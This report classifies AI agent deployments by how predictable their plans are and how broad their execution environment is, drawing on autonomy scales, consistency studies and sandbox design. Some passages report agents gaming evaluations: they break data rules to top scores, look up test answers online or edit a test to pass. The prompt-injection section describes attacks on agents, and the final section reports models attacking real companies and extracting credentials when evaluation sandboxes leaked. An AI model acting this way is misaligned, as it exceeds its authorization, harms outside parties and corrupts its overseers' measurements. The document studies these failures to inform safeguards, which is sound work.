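# Classifying AI agent deployments by the predictability of their plans and the breadth of their environment

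## What is being classified, and why

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and uses the results to choose the next ones. Organisations already run agents to answer customers, process documents and write software. How much supervision an agent needs depends only partly on its model, because the same model can edit a spare copy of a program on a machine with no network connection or the copy that thousands of customers are using.

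This report classifies deployments. A deployment is a model together with the software around it, its permissions and the place where it runs. Two properties of a deployment directly affect how well people can control it. Predictability is how far a person can know before a run which steps the system will take. Scope is the breadth of the execution environment, which consists of the files, machines, networks, accounts and people that the system's actions can affect. People can check steps they know in advance, and a narrow scope limits the damage a bad step can do. Few published schemes use exactly these two dimensions. The pairing is a way of interpreting those schemes, not an established standard.

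*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) argues that grading helps an organisation choose safeguards, such as a phased roll-out or a trial in a restricted environment, and helps settle who is liable when something goes wrong.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing software test, a short program that checks whether another program gives the right answer. The test started to fail after an update to a library, which is ready-made code that the tested program relies on. A date that should begin with the day now begins with the month.

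The language model cannot do this alone, since it only takes in and produces text. It runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that runs the loop, passes on tool calls and enforces limits. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside the model. The model replies with a call to the tool that runs tests. The harness first checks the call against the agent's permissions, which are rules for what kinds of action the agent can take and whether it must ask first. Running tests needs no approval in this deployment, so the harness runs them and adds the error message to the text that the model receives next. The message names a file, so the model calls tools to read the file, then change one line, then run the test again. The test passes, the model writes a short summary with no tool call,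 and the harness ends the run.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide this loop into planning, acting and observing, and count a system as an AI agent only if it has this loop. They also distinguish the harness from a "scaffold", the extra software that supplies tools and memory. Other writers use "scaffolding" or "orchestration" for both. The differences between these terms matter little for classification, because people can change all of this code without retraining the model.

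Nobody planned the steps of this run beforehand. The developer knew the goal and the tools, but the model chose the steps one at a time, and a different error message would probably have led it to a different file. We also cannot tell from the model's output how much was at stake, because the call that changed one line is the same text wherever the harness runs it. The harness could run it on the developer's laptop, which has saved passwords and a connection to the company network, or in a container, a package of files and programs that runs apart from the rest of the machine. If actions inside the container cannot affect anything outside it, the container is a sandbox.

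### Capability, autonomy and authorization

Capability is what a system can do, autonomy is how far it acts without people, and authorization is what people allow it to do. People often confuse the three, partly because the word "autonomous" has been used to cover all of them. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), researchers in robotics and AI long used the word for systems with the "ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently". That definition includes capability, authorization and autonomy, in that order. In casual use, the word later came to mean much the same as "automated", and SAE International stopped using it.

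The confusion also affects research results. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers from their field that mention autonomy. In 238 of them, the word was only a label. Of the 235 that stated or implied a definition, 178 meant the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. Only 18 used a sense that depends on what people do before the run. Kim and colleagues call this non-deterministic autonomy, and it is close to the idea of predictability. They also cite one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered trust. They attribute the difference to what the studies measured, which was human intervention in one and the robot's cognitive abilities in the other.

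*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the clearest separation for agents, treating autonomy as a decision that developers can make independently of an agent's capabilities and environment. It defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but processes calculations in the background all day has more autonomy than a far more capable agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

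Feng and colleagues illustrate the range by keeping the agent the same and varying only the user's role, in five steps from operator to observer. The agent has a model that can operate a graphical interface, tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and an ordinary computer that it shares with the user. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the low end, the user decides what to read and which data to download, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. In the middle, the agent draws up the research plan and does the reading. The user comments on the work and can pause it, but may have no way to take it over.

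In real software, the difference can depend on one setting. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, has a human-input parameter that can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" seeks a person's input after every step, while one set to "never" doesn't wait for input once it has started. Cihon and colleagues read the code of ten AutoGen applications and rated seven as never consulting the user and two as always doing so.

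Capability is still relevant to autonomy. Reid and colleagues point out that people often measure capability as success under given conditions, while many uses depend on reliability, meaning consistent success over repeated trials. An agent that repairs nine in ten failing tests may be impressive but still a poor candidate for running unattended.

An agent's scope depends on what it can affect, even if it is authorized to do less. A developer who wants to keep an agent away from the live system can add an instruction that forbids it to go there, or can take away the password. The instruction changes what the agent is allowed to do, but only taking away the password reduces its scope.

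### Older automation scales

*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to grade machines by their independence back to factory automation in the 1950s. Most schemes since then have used a single scale whose highest level is a machine that needs no operator.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed the classic scale of automation, with levels that run from complete human control to complete computer control. The scale came from work on remotely operated undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that it was a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. In a revised wording on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, level 1 means that a person does the whole task except for the machine's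 actual operation, and level 2 means that the person asks the computer to suggest options.

This scale reflects predictability only indirectly. A person who picks the option knows the next step before it happens, and loses that knowledge as the computer takes over the picking. But a computer that works entirely alone may still follow a routine that people wrote line by line, so the top of the scale can include both wholly predictable machines and quite unpredictable ones. The scale leaves out scope, so a mechanical arm has the same level whether it turns a loose nut on the seabed or opens a valve on an oil pipeline. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies in his book that the original paper never set out to give any.

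The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added the environment as a factor in classifying autonomy. In 2003 it convened practitioners from more than 20 government organisations who worked with unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2005) describes the detailed model that this group was building as a spreadsheet tool, and a simpler summary model. NIST's 2005 guidance, which Cihon and colleagues quote, characterises levels of autonomy "by factors including mission complexity and environmental difficulty". It reserves "fully autonomous" for a system expected to accomplish its mission without human intervention "within a defined scope", so even the highest level is relative to some boundary.

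Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from humans. They use a washing machine to explain why independence is not enough. It needs nobody during a wash cycle, but that alone does not give it a high level of autonomy. They say that averaging the three scores into a single index is possible but would probably be an oversimplification.

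This scheme already covers part of predictability. A machine counts as more independent when it generates a larger share of the mission plan, and when the plans it generates are complex and high-level. The environment axis matches scope less well than its name suggests. It covers factors such as terrain, light, weather and radio interference, most of which make the machine's job harder, and Huang and colleagues expect risk to grow with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can manage. This works for a robot crossing rubble but leaves out a good deal for an AI agent, because an agent may be able to do less damage in a harder environment. A tangled old program in a sealed container is hard to work on, but an agent there can harm nothing outside. A live payment system with one clearly labelled off switch is an easy environment, yet an agent there could stop real payments.

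J3016 comes nearest to treating scope as a separate dimension. Its six levels run from no driving automation (level 0) to full driving automation (level 5), and they depend on how the person and the system divide the driving, including who takes over after a failure. A system also has an operational design domain, the conditions under which its makers designed it to function, such as road type, weather, place and time of day. SAE International describes the system's role and these conditions as "orthogonal", so either can vary without the other, but for simplicity it combines them into one set of levels. Describing a feature at levels 1 to 4 accurately therefore requires both the level and the domain, a pair that SAE International calls a usage specification.

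A vehicle's automation level alone doesn't show how hard its driving task is. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep everything else out of their way. A level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has a much harder technical task despite its lower level.

An operational design domain differs somewhat from an agent's scope. The domain sets out the conditions a maker designed for, whereas scope covers everything the agent can affect, intended or not. The levels don't account for predictability, though a domain can make an agent's plan more predictable. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that may drive only by day, along specific roads from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, so anyone who knows that domain knows most of the truck's plan.

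Manufacturers assign these levels by design intent, since SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish them. Someone who falls asleep in the driver's seat of a level 3 car is therefore still meant to take over when the system signals. The level also applies to the feature in use rather than the whole car. One car can offer adaptive cruise control at level 1 and automated valet parking at level 4, much as one language model can be used in deployments with very different degrees of autonomy.

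SAE International rules out fractional levels of driving automation, but the car industry uses the terms "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". Porter and colleagues take this as a sign that a single scale gives too little detail. They expect such scales to work even less well for agents that pursue a loosely specified goal in open, changing environments. They grade the looseness of the specification, the environment and the independence from human control separately.

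### One repair job, four set-ups

The failing date test can help distinguish these notions in practice. Four deployments could share the goal of making the test pass again. Nobody approves individual steps in any of them, so human involvement during the run is the same. They differ in who chooses the steps and what those steps can access.

Set-up 1 is a fixed script, written by people, that runs in a container with no network connection. It runs a test and, if the test fails, restores a stored copy of the library version with which it last passed. It then runs the test again. If the test passes, the script copies the program to the address in the settings file, which is a folder inside the container. Otherwise, it stops and reports. No language model takes part, so the script is not an agent by Reid and colleagues' definition, but the comparison includes it as a case in which people know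 every step.

Set-up 2 runs an identical script, but its settings file contains the address of the live system that customers use and a key that system accepts, and the container can connect to that address. The key confers deployment rights, the right to put code or settings into a live system that others use. When the test passes, the script's last step now sends the program straight to customers.

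In set-up 3, an agent plans freely in an offline container, where it can read files, edit them and run tests. The model runs on a server elsewhere and the harness passes its tool calls into the container, but no program inside the container can open a connection outward. Nobody has listed the steps, so the agent might put back the old library, as the script does, or rewrite the function that prints the date. It might also edit the test to accept a date with the month first.

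The agent in set-up 4 has the same model and the same freedom to plan. It also has command-line access, which lets it run arbitrary text commands, and therefore most programs, on its machine. The machine has an internet connection and holds the live key. The agent can look up the library's release notes, download a different version, deploy the program and watch how the live system responds. The developer makes the same one-sentence request to repair the failing test.

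## How predictable an agent's plan is

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define AI agents as "computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* that every action in a deterministic environment has a single guaranteed effect. The effect of an action is uncertain in a non-deterministic environment.

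Both parts of the definition make an agent hard to predict. Nobody can write a context-specific plan before knowing the context, and even an expected step can have different results in different runs. In the date repair, the context includes an error message that the model reads only during the run. If the agent then tries to download another version of the library, the download may work in one run but not the next.

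### From a fixed program to free planning

Mitchell and colleagues, who argue against building fully autonomous agents, rank systems on a five-level scale. Each higher level shifts more decisions from people to the model.

| Step | What the model decides | What people still decide | Example from the date repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text of its output | Every step of the program | The program prints the model's explanation of the error message |
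| Router | Which prepared branch the program takes | What each branch does | The model judges whether the library is at fault, and the program takes one of two branches |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what arguments | Which functions are available and when the program asks for a call | The model picks a library version, and the program installs it |
| Multi-step agent | Which function to run next, with what arguments, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | The model reads files and tries library versions until it ends the run |
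| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | None of the program's steps | The model writes its own repair program and runs it |

At the three lower levels, people can read the code and count the decisions the model will make. A multi-step agent's run has no fixed length, because it continues until the model stops or the harness ends it.

The top two steps are hard to separate in practice. An agent in set-up 3 that edits a test and then runs it, for example, has written and run new code. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the top step for systems that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent's classification depends on its container as well as its tools. Their label "fully autonomous" also differs from Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy, because an agent could write all of its own code and still wait for its user's approval before running any of it.

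*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) divides systems more simply. A static-path system follows a workflow that people set beforehand, while a dynamic-path system works out its path during the run. The scripts in set-ups 1 and 2 have static paths, and the agents in set-ups 3 and 4 have dynamic ones. A router falls in between, since people wrote both branches but the model picks one.

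Whether people can set an agent's plan beforehand depends partly on the environment. Sifakis (2018) points out in *Autonomous Systems* that if a finite model describes the environment, an algorithm can compute a controller that contains every plan meeting the goal. A thermostat needs only rules for switching on and off. A self-driving car meets a changing and unpredictable number of other vehicles, so it has to compute short plans as it drives.

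### Three meanings of "predictable"

People use "predictable" in at least three senses. A system is listable if a person can write down every possible path before the run. It is repeatable if runs from the same starting point take the same path, and forecastable if a person can tell in advance how a run will turn out.

The script in set-up 1 is listable, with three paths. The test may pass at once, pass after the script restores the old library, or fail again. People can establish this by reading the code, and Cihon and colleagues also look at the code when they score an application. Establishing repeatability requires many runs, while checking whether people can forecast the plan means comparing a record of their forecasts with the results.

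A system can have one of these properties without the others. If an agent repairs the test every time but makes a different edit each time, its result is forecastable, but its path is neither listable nor repeatable. An agent that does the same thing on every run is repeatable, but someone who has never run it doesn't know what it will do.

If a system is listable, people can approve every path once and then let it run. If it is only repeatable, they have to rely on tests. A forecast of the result helps them decide whether to start a run, but doesn't give them any steps to check.

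Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "predictability" differently, to mean how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, an agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. They found that recent models have become noticeably better at this. However, on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks for general assistants, models did not clearly improve at distinguishing the tasks they had solved from those they had failed. The agents also rated their confidence only after finishing each task, which is too late to help someone decide whether to start the run.

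### Counting paths and measuring uncertainty

A program with three yes/no branches has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and a developer can test all of them. An agent that can call any of ten tools at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Checking a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. This count leaves out the arguments to each call, such as which file to read or what to write in it. With only 100 possible arguments for each tool, the agent has 1,000 options per step and 10⁶⁰ possible sequences.

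Most of those sequences make no sense, such as running the same test twenty times in a row, and a model would almost never choose them. The count therefore shows that an agent isn't listable, but it is little help in judging whether the agent is repeatable.

Entropy measures that second property. If p is the share of runs that take a given path, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all paths. The result, in bits, is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out which path a run took. Eight equally likely paths have an entropy of 3 bits.

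Suppose an agent with ten tools and twenty steps takes the same path in 97 of 100 runs and a different path in each of the other three. The entropy is 0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 3 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01), or about 0.24 bits. In the worst case, with the remaining 3% spread evenly over all the other possible paths, the entropy would be only about 2.2 bits.

Although this agent is not listable, it is more repeatable than some programs that are. For example, a program might have three branches that each go either way half the time, depending on how busy a network is. Two runs of that program take the same path 12.5% of the time, compared with about 94% for the agent.

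The low entropy doesn't show what happens in the three unusual runs. The agent could make a harmless extra check or delete a database. Testing may also miss such runs. A path that an agent takes in 3% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of never appearing in 100 test runs, and a path it takes in 1% of runs has more than a one in three chance.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, accidentally produced something like the 97-in-100 agent. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence of actions in over 99% of runs. The service that supplied the model was not fully applying a setting that Mehta had chosen to make the runs vary. After Mehta changed a second setting, the agent took an average of 3.2 different sequences in ten runs. The model was the same throughout, so a repeatability score applies to a particular deployment, including its settings and supplier,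 and may not hold if either changes.

### How far runs repeat

In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues knew of no rigorous work on how consistent agents are, but they expected agents to be less consistent at each higher level of their scale. Several groups have since run the same agents repeatedly on the same tasks.

Setting a model's temperature to zero does not make an agent fully repeatable. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, so at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. But Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that runs still differ. The servers that run models group their calculations differently from one moment to the next, which slightly changes how they round numbers. These small differences can change one word, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that word.

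Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses on 500 problems that users had reported in open-source software, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of problems that an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst rounds, and a temperature of zero never reduced the variation. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports a similar result for web development at temperature zero, where 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two identical rounds.

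An agent's average score can be predictable even when its results on individual tasks are not. *AgentLens* (2026) tested the same coding agent on 32 scenarios in each of five rounds. The average quality score was 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the agent solves it. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance on every task has the same success rate but scores 0.04. The first agent is much easier to supervise, because people can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task, with temperature at zero where the model allowed it, and found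 low or modest consistency of results for all of them.

The paths vary too, even when an agent has few tools. Mehta gave four models 200 questions that require combining facts from several texts. The agents could only search for a text, retrieve it or give an answer. Over ten runs per question, the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, while the least consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, took 4.2. Models answered correctly 82–87% of the time on questions where they took at most two sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they took four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes.

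*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's sequence of tool calls varies between runs, and separately how much the arguments vary. Six models, all now old, performed 19 office tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. The difference between two runs was the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tools into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. For example, "read, edit, test" and "read, test" differ by one deletion out of three, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Across all tasks, the average similarity was 0.87, while a comparable score for arguments averaged 0.69. Vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered both scores, so giving an agent a clearer task can make it somewhat more repeatable.

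Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents vary more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they take. A reviewer who knows that an agent will read files, edit them and run tests may still not know whether it will run the tests before or after editing them.

The unusual runs can matter most. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each under fixed settings. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Ten of the 312 runs, about 3%, broke the task's rules on data, for example by training the program on the file meant for evaluating it. Those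 ten included the seven highest scores, so a team that ran an agent many times and kept the best result would probably have picked a run that broke the rules.

An agent can be highly consistent and still perform badly. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve qualities of a program other than what it does, one agent scored 0.0 in all five rounds. Mehta found that on 5.5–10% of questions, depending on the model, an agent took at most two paths and its most common answer was wrong. Repeating the run doesn't help to spot such mistakes.

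### Fixing the plan in advance

Developers can make an agent more predictable by having it choose its steps before it reads anything that could change them. Much of the work on such designs is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that resist these attacks, three of which also make an agent's steps easier to predict.

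The strictest is the action selector, in which the model translates a request into one of several actions that people have prepared and never sees what the action returns. For example, a customer service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point them to the password settings. An action selector is close to a router on Mitchell and colleagues' ladder, and people can list everything it might do.

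Plan-then-execute allows more freedom. The model writes a fixed list of tool calls before the system runs any of them or brings in outside data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan has two steps: read the calendar and send an email to John Doe's address. An attacker who has planted an instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third step.

In code-then-execute, the model writes a whole program instead of a list. The program can call tools, pass untrusted text to other language models that have no tools, and branch depending on the results. This design shows that the ladder doesn't always track predictability. Writing and running new code is the top step, but here people can read all the code, and software can check it, before any of it runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks a finished plan against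 fixed security rules, such as rules on where information may flow, and lets it start only if it complies.

The model may still write a different plan on the next run, and nobody can list all the plans it might write. But the person supervising a run only needs to read the plan for that run, provided it is short enough to read.

The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it finds. In the date repair, a plan written before the first test could include a step for opening whichever file is named in the error message, but it would also have to anticipate every later surprise. The agent could write a new plan after each failure, but outside data would then influence the plan, and the developer would have to check each new one.

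Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this limitation, since all six designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Of the ten applications they examine, they consider plan-then-execute suitable for three: an assistant that finds and sorts files, an agent that queries databases, and an email and calendar assistant. For a software engineering agent, they recommend neither plan-then-execute nor code-then-execute. They suggest keeping untrusted text away from the model that can call tools, which leaves that model free to choose each step as it works.

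Developers could also fix only the riskiest part of a plan in advance. Sifakis describes automatic train shuttles, which usually use a precomputed controller for safety and compute commands during the trip to adjust for passenger load and comfort. Similarly, an agent could search for a repair by any method, then pass it to a human-written script that deploys it to the live system.

Training can also help, but only by making an agent's runs more repeatable. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) estimate how much two runs from the same point will disagree. They score each pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear, then add up the scores with less weight on later steps. Training models to keep this total low reduced run-to-run variation by up to 30.9% on one benchmark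 and 50.5% on another. Variation fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and the agents got further with their tasks in all eight. The agents could still adapt to what they found, but their users had no plan to read beforehand.

### Free arguments in a fixed plan

A fixed plan can still have surprising results if its arguments aren't fixed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that in their own example, an attacker can't add a step to the assistant's plan but can completely rewrite the email that John Doe receives.

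The problem is worse when a tool can do many things. Raj and colleagues class the coding agent SWE-Agent as having a static path, presumably because every round has the same form: the model issues a command and the machine runs it. Its only tool is Bash, which gives it command-line access. Anyone can therefore predict which tool it will use in each of twenty calls, but the prediction is useless because each call could run almost any program.

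In Yagubyan's study, runs with similar sequences of tools succeeded 90.2% of the time, against 61.2% for the less similar half, while variation in arguments had no clear relation to success. This is only weak evidence that free arguments are harmless, because the tools did narrow things such as looking up a contact or creating a calendar event, much of the variation was in wording (for example, "Alice" and "alice"), and nobody was attacking the agents. Arguments can matter more with other tools. In a command that deletes files, for example, changing a single character can make it delete a whole folder instead of one file.

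How much people need to know about a tool's arguments therefore depends on the tool. If the tool only looks up contacts, it is probably enough to know that the agent will call it. If the tool runs commands, people need to know the command. Many tools lie between these two, and developers can fix some arguments and leave others open. The calendar plan, for example, fixes the recipient of the email but leaves its text open.

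### More capable models

A more capable model might take a less predictable path to a more predictable result. For example, it can repair a program in more ways, so it may use a different one each time, but nearly all of them work. If this is right, grading agents by how predictable their paths are would penalise the most reliable ones.

Some evidence supports both parts of this idea. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary because they have several solutions available. On results, *EvoWeb* (2026) tested newer models on building and changing web applications, with three rounds each. Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Among three versions of GPT 5.6, the best scored 0.622 with a standard deviation of 0.007, and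 the weakest scored 0.277 with a standard deviation of 0.043. Three rounds give only a rough estimate of this variation, and a steady overall grade can hide changes in individual tasks, as it did in *AgentLens*.

Other findings don't fit as well. In Mehta's study, the two most accurate models also took the fewest different paths. Rabanser and colleagues found that even the newest models they tested were not reliably more consistent in their results on both benchmarks. They agree that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

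The steps an agent takes and the result it reaches can vary separately. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compares 143,209 runs and finds that agents with nearly equal success rates can work in different ways, and that these differences recur across projects and programming languages. An organisation that replaces one model with another of equal skill may therefore see the same results but different steps from those its staff have learned to expect.

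A forecast of the result also covers only what people choose to measure. Suppose the agent in set-up 4 gets the date test to pass in 999 of 1,000 runs. That result is highly predictable, but the agent could achieve it by repairing the program, or by changing the test and sending the faulty program to customers. The success rate is the same in both cases, so a developer has to look at the agent's steps to know which will happen.

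## How broad the execution environment is

The agents in set-ups 3 and 4 use the same model and may make the same bad edit to the date test. In set-up 3, the developer finds the edit in a container and deletes it, but in set-up 4 customers may already be using the faulty program. A developer can see this difference by asking what the agent's actions can change, without knowing anything about its plan.

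"Change" has to include changes in who knows something. An agent that copies a customer list to a public website leaves the original list unchanged, but the company can't undo the disclosure once strangers have read it. Even an agent with "read-only" internet access can send information out, because requesting a web page sends the page's address to somebody else's server, and that address can contain text such as a password.

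### Five grades of scope

Common environments fall roughly into five grades, according to what an agent in them can change.

| Grade | What the agent's actions can change | A bad step in the date repair |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | What the reader knows or believes | The model suggests a wrong fix, and the developer decides whether to try it |
| Offline container | Files and programs inside the container | The agent ruins its copy of the program, and the developer makes a new copy |
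| Container with internet access | Also outside systems that accept the agent's requests | The agent posts private code on a public forum while looking for help |
| User's own machine | Also the user's files, saved passwords and accounts | The agent deletes a folder of unrelated work |
| Live company systems | Also services and records that customers or staff rely on | The agent sends customers a program that misreads their dates |

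This is one possible scale, and Cihon and colleagues use a coarser one with three grades. The lowest grade applies only if a person reads the model's text and decides what to do with it. If another program automatically runs any code the model writes, the grade depends on where that program runs.

The type of machine is only a rough guide to how broad the environment is. Set-up 2 runs in a container but can put programs into the live system, so it has the highest grade, as does set-up 4. Set-ups 1 and 3 are offline containers. A useful record would also list the systems each set-up can reach, since the agent in set-up 4 can contact the rest of the internet and the script in set-up 2 can't.

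Reid and colleagues instead divide environments by who governs them. One organisation may govern every agent involved, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may interact on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. At each step, the organisation that deploys the agent loses direct control over more of the safeguards. A company can restore its own database from a backup, but it has to ask a stranger to restore theirs. This is one reason internet access matters so much, even for an agent with no passwords.

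Scope can also spread from one agent to another. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary. The accounting agent can't contact customers, yet the data it read reaches one, and anyone grading the three agents separately would probably miss this.

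A broader environment can distort test results without harming anyone. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched records of its past evaluations and found that some models had used the internet to look up answers to security exercises. A team that tested such an agent online would overestimate how well it works offline.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox consists of several restrictions, and people can apply some without the others. Suppose the agent in set-up 3 runs a command to install a different version of the date library.

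The command starts a process, which is a running program. A container prevents its processes from seeing or stopping programs elsewhere on the machine. These processes normally still share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape the container. A virtual machine avoids this weakness because it is a simulated computer with its own kernel, but the software that runs the simulation can also have flaws.

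The process reads and writes files that normally belong to the container and disappear when someone deletes the container. But developers often attach a folder from the host machine so that the agent can work on a real project. Unless they make the folder read-only, the agent can change or delete anything in it. Even if the folder is read-only, the agent may be able to read passwords from a settings file in it.

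The process needs a network connection to download the library, and the restrictions on processes and files don't block it. Cihon and colleagues note that AutoGen, by default, runs code in a container that can't directly alter its host but can access the internet. This protects the developer's laptop but not other people's computers. Developers can block every outward connection, as in set-up 3, or allow only certain addresses. An allowed site may accept uploads as well as downloads, so the agent may still be able to publish something even if the list is short.

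Network rules determine which systems an agent can contact, and credentials such as passwords and keys affect what those systems let it do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that sandboxes for cybersecurity tests connect only to the service that runs the model, and that testers keep the keys for this service outside the sandbox. The harness can add a key after a request has left the sandbox, so the agent can't copy the key, though it can still make any request that the harness forwards. Withholding keys doesn't protect outside systems that have weak passwords or none.

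Installing the library also uses memory, disk space and processor time. Limits on these stop a runaway program from slowing down or crashing other programs on the machine. These limits hardly affect scope, because a command that deletes a database needs very little computing power.

The harness can also end the run after a set time. This limits how much the agent can do, but it doesn't undo its earlier actions or stop programs the agent has started on other machines.

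Some developers add a checkpoint that inspects each action just before it takes effect. Chen and colleagues built one and tested it on 1,220 recorded cases. It caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 2.0% of safe cases. They guarantee a check only for actions that pass through the checkpoint. If it approves a command that starts a program, it may never inspect what that program does next.

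### Speed and reversibility

Two environments can be equally broad but differ in how fast they change and in whether people can undo what happens there.

Porter and colleagues grade an environment's "dynamism" from 0 to 5, according to how often, how quickly and how much it changes. They grade diversity separately, according to how many kinds of things the environment contains and how much they interact. An agent that trades one company's shares through one account has a narrow environment that changes every second, while an agent that corrects a national archive's catalogue has a much broader one that may barely change in a week. A proposed correction will still make sense if an archivist reviews it tomorrow, but changes in the market may make a proposed trade a bad idea before anyone has read it.

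Reversibility matters even more in some cases. Suppose an agent controls only one heater and three valves on a reactor in a chemical plant. A wrong setting could start a reaction that overheats and bursts the vessel. Returning the heater to its old setting won't repair the vessel or heal anyone injured.

Now suppose another agent can edit every file in a company's main code repository, which hundreds of developers use. The repository keeps all earlier versions, so if the agent damages 10,000 files, a developer can restore them with a few commands.

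Both environments are live company systems. The agent can change only four things in the reactor environment and many thousands in the repository, yet the reactor clearly needs closer supervision. Defining scope as the worst damage an agent could do would give the reactor the higher grade, but it would hide what kind of safeguard each environment needs. Backups and a record of changes may be enough for the repository, while the reactor needs a check before each risky action or a physical limit on the temperature.

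Changes to the repository are reversible only if the agent can't delete the stored versions and someone notices the damage before too much later work depends on it. If the company's software automatically sends each change to customers, restoring the files doesn't undo what the faulty version did on customers' computers. And if the agent publishes a password, the company can replace it but can't recover whatever people used it to take in the meantime.

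### Intended and actual environments

Porter and colleagues grade the environment in which people intend to deploy a system, which is reasonable for a system that doesn't exist yet. But in 2026, several AI companies discovered that their agents had been working in far broader environments than anyone intended.

The agents were taking cybersecurity tests built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, an agent has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on without either knowing.

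Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, involving four models and seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and attacked it instead. Across four runs, the model extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

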